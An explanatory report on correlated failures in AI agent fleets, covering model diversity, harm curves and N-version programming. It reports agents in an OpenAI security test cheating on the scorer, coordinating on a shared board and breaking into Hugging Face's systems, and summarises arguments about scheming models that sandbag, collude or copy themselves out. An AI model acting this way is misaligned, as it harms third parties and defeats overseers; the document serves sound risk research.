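# Reducing correlated failure in AI agent fleets through model diversity and staged rollout

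## What does it mean for a fleet of AI agents to fail together?

A fleet of AI agents fails together when many of its agents go wrong in the same way at about the same time. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps towards a goal. It reads information, uses tools such as a browser or a payment system, and works with little human supervision. Organisations have begun to run many such agents side by side. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes using a single base model for all of them as the status quo, since uniform agents are easier to maintain and predict than a mixture. But whatever causes one copy of the model to fail may cause the others to fail too. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently.

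A company might use 1,000 agents to handle supplier invoices. Each agent compares an invoice with the purchase order, then either schedules the payment or passes the case to a clerk. Together, the agents are the company's fleet. Each is an instance, or running copy, of a model. A model is a trained network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer set during training. The company is the operator, which deploys the agents but did not train the model. An agent's configuration is everything apart from the weights: the prompt containing its instructions, its tools, its memory, the sampling settings (which control how random the output is) and the surrounding software.

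### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose each of the fleet's 1,000 invoice agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, where failing means approving payments it should have stopped. On average, one agent fails per day. That average is the same whether the agents fail independently or all fail together on one day in a thousand and none fail on the other days.

| | Agents fail independently | Agents all fail together |
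|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with five or more failures | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | practically 0 | 69% |

If every agent handles 200 invoices a day, the clerks at the first company have about 200 doubtful invoices to correct on a typical day, and they can plan for that. The clerks at the second company have none to correct for years, then 200,000 at once. They get little warning from past records, because their fleet has a better than two in three chance of getting through its first year without a failure.

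Most real fleets probably lie between these extremes. A correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how strongly the failures of two agents coincide, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical failures. If each of n agents fails with probability p, and every pair has the same ρ, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The last term grows with fleet size, so a correlation that looks negligible between two agents matters a lot among 1,000. With ρ = 0.01, one agent's failure raises the chance that a particular other agent fails on the same day from 0.1% to only about 1.1%, but the variance for all 1,000 agents is about eleven times what it would be if they failed independently.

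A whole fleet fails together only when its agents share a weakness and a trigger sets it off in all of them at once. A trigger is an input, date or situation that brings out an otherwise hidden failure. For example, a new invoice layout that the model misreads does limited damage if one small supplier uses it, but stops the whole fleet if a popular accounting package adopts it overnight. Sampling adds some variation, so a few instances may read the new layout correctly by luck, but the operator can hardly rely on that.

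### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents at OpenAI failed together. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, later examined the records on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the agents had tasks with no permitted solution; ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity in a shared internal service, and began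 to leave messages there.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass off a cheat as an honest solution. According to OpenAI's own technical report, published the same month, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its agents until 20 July.

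The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had concluded from a paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag (the piece of data that proves success) obtained by unintended means. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so a shortcut the agents had worked out within hours would have earned full marks. Because of this mistake, hundreds of agents spent days on a problem they did not need to solve.

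The shared model may explain some of the agents' common behaviour. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Some of the common behaviour appeared before the agents had others to copy. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two groups of agents had separately come up with the same unusual idea, as one would expect from copies of one model with similar tasks. Their training may have prepared them for it, though, since agents in OpenAI's training runs had been using message boards of this kind since May.

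Imitation clearly also played a part. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked and another posted a reproduction. Several agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97, an assignment from another agent or a division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. The researchers did not have time to check this classification closely.

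Reid and colleagues distinguish these two causes. They use "monoculture collapse" for correlated failures that arise because agents run on the same or similar models, and "conformity bias" for errors that agents reinforce in one another as they interact. An operator could separate the two by running the same model on the same tasks, once with a message board and once without, and counting the agents that misbehave each time. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the July incident because OpenAI had locked away the research model afterwards. The incident therefore shows that hundreds of agents can go wrong at once, but not how many would have done so if they had not been in contact with one another.

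The 700 attackers were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, and at least one agent on the board recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Some of the attackers ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Sol agents produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because they showed contact with the board, but made up only about 5% of the attackers. That is about 35 agents, or roughly 29% of the Sol agents on the board, compared with about 62% for the research model. Agents had different budgets and started at different times, so differences between the models may explain little of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that agents on a second model from the same developer can fail in the same way as the first, though perhaps less often.

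### Three remedies

An operator can try to prevent its whole fleet from failing together by varying its agents' models, configurations or update times. The invoice company could run 500 agents on one developer's model and 500 on another's, in the hope that the two models won't both misread the same layout. It could keep one model and give groups of agents different prompts and tools, so that a badly worded instruction reaches only some of them. Or it could give a new version to 20 agents first and watch them before updating the other 980.

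Much of the case for the first two remedies comes from a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They analyse the problem but leave the organisations concerned to fix it. They illustrate it with an imaginary bank whose five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the model misclassifies, all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree. To find such blind spots in advance, Reid and colleagues advise practitioners to compare the agents' base models, fine-tuning and prompts, then give all the agents the same new cases and measure how similar their answers are. They caution that two agents may word the same idea differently and so look more diverse than they are.

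Gradient Institute's follow-up explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, recommends that designers vary foundation models, training approaches, prompting strategies and reasoning frameworks, even if this makes individual agents somewhat less consistent or efficient. It also warns that a system with several nominally different models can still be a monoculture, because developers train on similar data with similar methods, so their models share many errors.

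Neither publication proposes that an operator update its agents at different times. Reid and colleagues come close by calling for agents to be retested after any software update, and for new systems to pass through simulation, a sealed test environment and a small pilot before full deployment. Staggered updates are an older practice among software companies, which release a new version to a few machines before the rest.

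Model diversity and staged rollout don't prevent every collective failure. An agent that misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 can pass the error to a purchasing agent that runs on a different model, and the purchasing agent then orders materials for ten times the real demand. Agents with conflicting goals can also work against each other, however different their models are. On miscoordination, conflict and collusion, Reid and colleagues refer to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

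### Two purposes of diversity

"Diversity" can mean two arrangements, which an operator might want for different reasons. The first limits how many agents fail at once. Suppose the invoice company splits its fleet evenly between two models and sends each invoice to a single agent, as before. If each model has one bad day in a thousand and the bad days are independent, 500 agents fail on about two days in a thousand, and all 1,000 fail together only once in a million days. The average is still one failure per day, so over many years the company approves as many bad invoices as it did with one model, but a bad day almost always involves 500 agents instead of 1,000.

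The other purpose is to let one model catch another's errors. The company sends every invoice to both models and pays only if both approve. This roughly doubles the computing work, but it can reduce the number of wrong payments as well as spread them out. If each model approves 1 in 1,000 bad invoices and their errors are independent, both will approve about 1 bad invoice in a million. If the models always err on the same invoices, the second check doesn't prevent any more wrong payments.

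The Gradient Institute bases its argument mainly on this second purpose. Its examples are groups of agents that check one another's work and language models that judge other models' output. Agreement in such a system is normally taken as a sign of reliability, but a shared blind spot also produces agreement. The institute therefore advises overseers to treat unanimous answers in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning.

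Wijk and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they investigated the July incident. They had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second agent that reviewed the description replied that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators think human researchers would have avoided most of these errors, but they don't compare the agents with another developer's model, so it is unknown whether one would have judged more severely.

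Two models can check each other's work yet fail to keep half the fleet in working order. Suppose that a change in tax rules causes both of the company's models to start making mistakes on the same morning, but one misreads domestic invoices and the other foreign ones. The models can still check each other, since one of them is right about any given invoice, but neither half of the fleet is working properly.

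## When does splitting a fleet across several models reduce the expected harm?

Splitting a fleet across several models reduces the expected harm if harm grows more than proportionally with the number of agents that fail at once, but increases it if a single failing agent can do most of the damage. If the models are equally reliable, splitting doesn't change the average number of failing agents, only how many tend to fail at once. These results apply when each agent does its own share of the work and no model checks another's.

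### The average and the spread

Suppose the invoice company divides its 1,000 agents equally among k models. On any given day, each model fails with probability p, and when it fails, so do all of its agents. The correlation ρ is now between the failures of two models, and is the same for every pair.

If a fleet is split evenly across k models, each of which fails with probability p, the share of the fleet that fails is the number of failing models divided by k. Each model adds p/k to the expected share, so the expected share is p, regardless of how many models there are or how correlated their failures are.

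The variance of the number of failing models follows the earlier formula for agents, with k in place of n. It is the sum of k variances, each p(1 − p), and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). Dividing by k² gives the variance of the failing share:

p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

If a fleet runs on a single model that fails with probability p, the variance of the share of the fleet that fails is p(1 − p). Splitting the fleet equally across five independent models with the same failure probability cuts that variance to a fifth. If the five models always fail together (ρ = 1), the variance doesn't change, and the company does the extra work of running five models without lowering its risk.

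### The effective number of models

A set of k models with correlation ρ gives the same variance as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent models, which is called the effective number of models. With ρ = 0.4, five models have an effective number of 5/2.6, or about 1.9. A hundred models raise it only to 2.46, and adding more can't raise it above 1/ρ, or 2.5.

| Correlation ρ | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | Ceiling |
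|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for errors on individual questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that classified software, which made them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

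These figures may not apply to a fleet. Kohli's models got between 28% and 36% of the questions wrong, whereas the invoice company worries about rare days on which a whole model fails. Such failures could be more or less correlated than everyday errors, and an operator that has seen only one or two of them can't estimate ρ reliably.

The ceiling also depends on every pair of models being equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling only for that case. In Kohli's data, the correlation between two models ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Two models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones at the low end of that range and 1.2 at the high end. An operator may therefore gain more by choosing two models that fail differently than by adding a third and a fourth at random.

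A similar limit applies when models vote on the same case. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under one standard statistical model of equally correlated errors, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of models leaves some error. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.4, the formula gives a remaining error of about 2%.

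### More failures, but smaller ones

If p = 1%, a fleet of 1,000 invoice agents that all use one model fails on one day in a hundred, or three or four days a year. If the fleet is split evenly across five independent models, the chance that at least one model fails on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which is about 18 days a year. On nearly all of those days, only one model fails, so 200 agents fail instead of 1,000. Two or more models fail together on about one day in a thousand, and all five on one day in ten billion.

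Correlation has its largest effect on the chance that every model fails at once. Suppose that on a random 40% of days the five models either all fail or all work, and on the other days they fail independently. This gives ρ = 0.4, and all five now fail on one day in 250. A different pattern with the same ρ would give a different figure, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

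### The harm curve

To decide whether many small failures are better than a few large ones, the company needs to know its harm curve, which gives the total harm when a share x of the fleet fails. A simple family of curves is x^η, scaled so that a total failure has a harm of 1. If η is above 1, the curve is convex, and the failure of half the fleet does less than half the harm of a total failure. If η is below 1, the curve is concave, and the same failure does more than half.

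With one model, harm is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, so the expected harm is p. With k independent models and a small p, only one model fails on nearly every day that has a failure. Such days have a probability of about kp, and each causes harm of (1/k)^η. The expected harm is therefore about p × k^(1−η).

| η | Harm when one of five models fails, relative to a total failure | Expected harm with five models, relative to one model |
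|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | about one fifth |
| 1 | 20% | the same |
| 0.5 | 45% | about 2.2 times |
| close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 5 times |

Correlation changes the size of these effects but can't reverse them. A convex curve lies below the straight line between no failure and total failure, so the harm on any day is at most the failing share. The average failing share is p, so the expected harm is at most p, the expected harm with one model. A concave curve lies above that line, so splitting the fleet can't reduce the expected harm. With η = 2 and ρ = 0.4, five models cut the expected harm to about 52% of what one model would cause, compared with 21% if they were independent. These results assume equally reliable models. A less reliable one raises the average failing share, which can cancel the gain.

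If harm jumps once the number of errors passes a threshold, splitting a fleet across two models can increase the expected harm even when splitting it across five would greatly reduce it. Suppose the company's clerks can correct 50,000 invoices before the payments become final, and the bank freezes the company's account if they miss any. With one model, a failure affects 200,000 invoices, as before, so the bank freezes the account on 1% of days. With two independent models, each failure affects 100,000 invoices, which is still too many for the clerks, and the bank freezes the account on about 2% of days. With five, a single failure affects 40,000 invoices, which the clerks can correct, so the bank freezes the account only when two or more models fail, on about one day in a thousand.

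### Which harms have which shape

Harm is often convex when agents depend on a limited reserve of help or spare capacity. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before going. According to *Waymo's Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled taxis blocked others. *Axios' Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire.

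A waiting taxi holds up the cars behind it, and several hundred waiting at once can stop traffic and delay the help they need to get moving. Still, a second driving model might not have prevented the backlog. The blackout affected every taxi, and if both models had asked for confirmation, all the taxis would have competed for the same help.

Harm can also be convex because failing agents change the conditions the others work in. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in financial markets, where correlated agents act on a shared state and their errors can compound over time. A few agents that misjudge a share's value will hardly move its price, but a large group can move it far enough to mislead the rest.

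Harm is roughly linear in the number of failures when each failure adds its own separate harm. If the invoice company loses £300 on every wrong payment and can easily afford the total, it loses the same amount on average with one model as with five.

Harm is concave in the number of failing agents when one agent can do most of the damage. If an agent publishes the company's customer database, a second agent that publishes it adds little harm. If each model has a 1% chance of causing such a leak on a given day, splitting the fleet across five independent models raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 4.9%, and so increases the expected harm.

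These harm curves resemble the kinds of system Varian describes in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Linear harm corresponds to systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort. The leaked database corresponds to "weakest link" systems, which are only as reliable as the person who makes the least effort. An extremely convex harm curve corresponds to "best shot" systems, where the greatest single effort decides the outcome, so one sound agent is enough to prevent the damage.

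Splitting a fleet across several models may reduce some harms while making others more likely. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, give the example of a fleet of agents that write and release software. A faulty release causes an outage that engineers can reverse, but an agent with enough permissions can also permanently delete a live database. A second model may limit how many services go down at once, but it also adds another model that might delete the database. They find that checks after the event don't help with irreversible harms, though this follows almost directly from their assumption that such checks come too late. They recommend taking the dangerous permission away from the agents or limiting how many agents have it.

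### Nardo's argument that harm is mostly convex

Cleo Nardo's *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025) applies the harm curve to scheming, a more extreme failure that worries some safety researchers. A scheming model secretly pursues its own goals while behaving well in tests. Copies of one model would probably either all scheme or all be honest. An operator that can't tell which models, if any, are scheming could run only the one it trusts most, or it could run a mixture, in which some models might be honest even if others are not. Nardo argues that the better choice depends on how the probability of a catastrophe grows with the share of schemers.

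Nardo thinks the curve is mostly convex because a few honest agents could do a lot to stop the rest. They could report a conspiracy to humans, point out hidden triggers in code that looks safe, or save evidence before the schemers delete it. They would also try their best in tests of ability, which would reveal skills that schemers were hiding. Even if two models accused each other and humans couldn't resolve the dispute, the humans would know that at least one of the models was scheming.

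Nardo also lists ways a small number of schemers could cause a catastrophe alone. One might copy itself to an outside server, leak secrets, blackmail someone or corrupt the training data of later models. In some research projects, sabotaging 5% of the work might be enough. Harm would be linear if the outcome depended on one decision and the operator picked an agent at random to make it. On balance, Nardo thinks it more likely that one honest agent could prevent a catastrophe than that one schemer could cause one.

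The post illustrates the possible benefit of a mixture with an example of one trusted model and nine more suspicious ones. There is a 20% chance that all of them scheme and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60% of cases they scheme independently, the trusted model with probability 10% and each of the others with probability 20%. If only the trusted model runs, the probability of a catastrophe is 26%. With η = 5, the best mixture gives the trusted model about 19% of the work and lowers the probability to about 20%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the case in which all ten models scheme, where no mixture of them helps. With η = 1 or less, the operator should use only the trusted model.

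Nardo's follow-up post, *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* (2026), adds that an operator can have too much diversity. In its formal model, a shared training process tends to produce schemers with probability p, and each model departs from that tendency with probability ε. For a large number of models, the probability of a catastrophe is

c[p(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)ε^η]

where c is the probability of a catastrophe if every model schemes. Take p = 10%, c = 1 and η = 2. The result is 10% with no variation, 9% with ε = 10% and 13% with ε = 30%. Too much variation hurts because it also turns models that would have been honest into schemers. A more convex curve justifies more variation. With η = 5, the best value of ε is about 37%, and the probability of a catastrophe falls to 1.6%. If η is below 1, any variation increases the danger, at least when p is below one half. Nardo states this result without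 that condition, but it fails for some higher values of p.

A commenter on the 2025 post questions whether the curve is convex for an important threat, the theft of a model's weights. The commenter compares two fleets. The first has a 50% chance of consisting entirely of misaligned agents, whose goals conflict with the operator's. In the second, half the actions are certain to come from a misaligned model. If an entirely misaligned fleet steals the weights 30% of the time, the first fleet's risk is 15%. The second fleet is safer only if its misaligned agents, with half as many opportunities, succeed less than 15% of the time.

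Fewer opportunities alone probably won't bring the figure that low. Even if attempts succeeded independently, halving their number would only cut the chance that at least one succeeds from 30% to 1 − √0.7, or 16.3%. After talking to two researchers who work on controlling untrusted agents, the commenter expects fewer opportunities to help much less than that. The rest of the reduction would have to come from honest agents catching the others, and the commenter is unsure whether they would catch enough. The commenter still favours mixed fleets for other reasons, and suggests an experiment to measure the effect.

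Another commenter asks what happens if the schemers share a bias and collude. Nardo's post assumes that schemers from different models are as dangerous as those from the same model, but suggests they would probably cooperate less well, since they might have incompatible goals and find it harder to signal to one another. Neither side offers measurements, so the shape of the curve for scheming models is still a matter of judgement.

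Nardo's reasons for convexity also don't apply to most ordinary failures. An invoice agent that works correctly usually has no chance to notice that agents on another model are misreading their invoices. Harm in the invoice fleet is convex if the clerks become overloaded, which the company can estimate from their capacity.

### Shocks that reach every agent

An operator may also care more about its worst days than its average day. Nagaraj and Lee measure these with expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, or another chosen fraction. Their Theorem 2.4 shows that adding agents to a fleet on one shared model doesn't remove the risk of a fault in that model.

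The theorem assumes that each agent's harm is the sum of two parts. One comes from a shock to the shared model, which either occurs or doesn't, and the agents' average exposure to it doesn't shrink as the fleet grows. The other part is the agent's own. These individual parts have the same distribution with a finite variance, and they are independent of one another and of the shock. The shock must also be rare enough to fit within the worst cases that the measure covers. As the fleet grows, the individual parts average out, and the expected shortfall per agent approaches

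Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

Here M is the size of the shock, p is its probability and μ is the average individual harm. The shortfall measures harm in the worst 1 − τ of cases. With M = 1, p = 3%, μ = 0.15 and τ = 95%, the shortfall is 0.75, although the average harm is only 0.18. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration. They say that how to estimate such values is largely unsolved, since an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none.

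In the same calculation, splitting the fleet equally among five independent models, each with a 3% chance of a shock of the same size, lowers the expected shortfall from 0.75 to about 0.38 and leaves the average harm at 0.18. A company that could survive many moderate losses but not one very large one therefore has a reason to split its fleet even when harm is linear.

Using different models may not be enough if the agents influence one another. In Theorem 2.18, Nagaraj and Lee assume that the agents share no model, prompt or tool, and that their individual harms are independent with a positive average μ. Each agent's total harm is its individual harm plus a fraction λ of its peers' average total harm. This fraction is higher under stress, such as in a disorderly market, and all the agents come under stress together. The average total harm per agent is μ/(1 − λ), so it jumps across the fleet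 whenever λ does.

Suppose λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress, and stress occurs 3% of the time. With μ = 0.15 as before, the average harm is 0.167 in calm conditions and 0.375 under stress. The overall average is 0.173, but the expected shortfall is 0.292, and adding more agents or different models does not reduce it. The July attack on Hugging Face partly resembles this case, since agents joined in after seeing others succeed, but most of those agents also shared a model.

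Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has tested it. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models replaced finance professionals in a classic test of herding. Without special instructions, the models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the humans. When told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the situations where doing so was profitable. An operator can therefore influence λ through its prompts, but the experiment didn't compare calm with stressful conditions.

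The remedy in Theorem 2.18 is to divide the agents into groups that respond only to their own members and come under stress independently. The benefit grows slowly as groups are added. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the expected shortfall exceeds the average by 0.119 with one group, 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. The benefit also depends on the groups being under stress at different times, which an operator can't arrange when a disturbance affects the whole market.

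## What did earlier attempts to diversify software find?

Programs written separately to the same specification fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, yet a vote among them can still be more reliable than a single program. Software engineers began measuring this in the 1980s, and in 2026 researchers repeated their best-known experiment with AI coding agents.

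### N-version programming

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed having several teams separately write programs to the same specification, then running all the programs on every input and taking the majority output. They called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Engineers already used a similar method for hardware, with three copies of a component and a voter, so that one copy could wear out without harm. Copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, so the versions have to be written separately.

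The promised gain depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two are wrong on about 3 inputs in a million. With five versions, a majority is wrong on about 1 input in 100 million.

Some supporters also hoped to save money. If the vote corrected individual mistakes, each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Engineers could also test two versions on many inputs and treat matching outputs as correct, although this would miss mistakes that both versions shared.

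By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their outputs differed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe state to fall back on. The invoice company uses the same arrangement if it pays only when two models approve.

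### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when working separately. They gave the same specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another.

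Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

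Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two times expected if their failures had been independent.

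About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The student with the most experience with this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that programs may share faults because some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, or because compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

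They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They advised against using it where lives depended on it until there was more evidence, but thought that a larger number of versions might make up for the shared faults. Their own results support this. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, though few projects could have paid for that many programs.

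### Why separate programs fail together

A year earlier, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had explained how programs could fail together even if their programmers never communicated. The theory assumes a large population of programmers who could have written a version. The difficulty of each input x is θ(x), the share of these programmers whose program would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails.

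If two programmers work separately, their versions both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives the probability that both fail:

p² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p², where p is the probability that one fails. Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance in difficulty adds to that probability.

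Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on these half the time and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Both versions fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs. This is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent, which is 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025%. The correlation ρ between their failures is about 0.5, although neither programmer influenced the other.

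Difficulty also determines whether a vote helps. In each row of the following table, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs.

| Share of inputs that are difficult | Share of versions that fail on a difficult input | Failure rate with a vote of three | Failure rate with a vote among very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all equally difficult) | 0.5% | 0.0075% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.14% | practically 0 |
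| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.56% | 0.625% |

Adding voters makes a correct majority more likely when fewer than half of the versions fail on an input, but makes a wrong majority more likely when more than half fail. For an invoice company whose models vote, the worst documents are therefore those that most models misread, while a layout that confuses only one model in ten is much less of a problem.

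Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they illustrated the theory with assumed values. In their main example, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if the versions failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

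Their result is an average over versions chosen at random. Two particular versions can fail on entirely different inputs. They would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but a project has to find such a pair to benefit.

### Different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. An input that is difficult with one method may be easy with another, so each method has its own difficulty function. If methods A and B have average failure probabilities p_A and p_B, the probability that a version from each fails on the same input is

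p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be zero or negative. Suppose again that 1% of inputs each cause half of the versions written with method A to fail, and that 1% do the same for method B. If these are the same inputs, joint failures occur on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If the two groups of inputs overlap only by chance, the figure falls to the 0.0025% expected under independence. If they don't overlap at all, a version written with method A never fails on the same input as one written with method B.

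Hiring different people therefore isn't enough to make the covariance small. Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a series of decisions and show that methods that differ in those decisions are likely to produce versions that behave differently. For AI models, the corresponding question is whether the inputs that make one developer's model fail also make another's fail.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using diverse versions improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. Engineers who can't assume that versions fail independently have to assess how strongly the failures depend on one another in their own system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing and debugging make each version more reliable but can also make the versions less diverse.

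### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Programmers largely limited N-version programming to safety-critical systems because three versions cost about three times as much to write as one. Language models have removed much of that cost, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, and programmers have begun to experiment with many versions again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. Using five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, they had 23 models each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer on at least one of the 200 acceptance tests. They then tested the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

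Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, but one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected number. Without that program, only about 30 joint failures would be expected, and the observed number would hardly change.

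Changing the programming language didn't prevent shared failures. Among the programs in each language, at least two failed together on 419 tests. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Using a different coding tool helped only a little. The two programs in a pair failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-tool pairs and 55% of different-tool pairs. Their failures had no positive correlation in 12% of same-tool pairs and 32% of different-tool pairs. Each tool ran its own set of models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the model. Another experiment from 2026 separates the effects of model, language and prompt.

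### Why voting helped anyway

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members failed. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, while a group of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 tests, more than all the others combined. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures, and the vote's 131 would be only a quarter lower. Voting still helps when the bad program can't be identified in advance. This one had passed the same 200 acceptance tests as the others, and no group that included it failed on more than 419 tests.

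Voting was much less effective against mistakes that the programs shared. The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests. A group of three then fails on those tests if it contains at least two of the 18, and 31% of groups do. Multiplying 419 by that share gives an average of 131 failures per group, almost exactly what Ron and colleagues report. Nearly all the failures that remain after voting thus come from those 419 tests.

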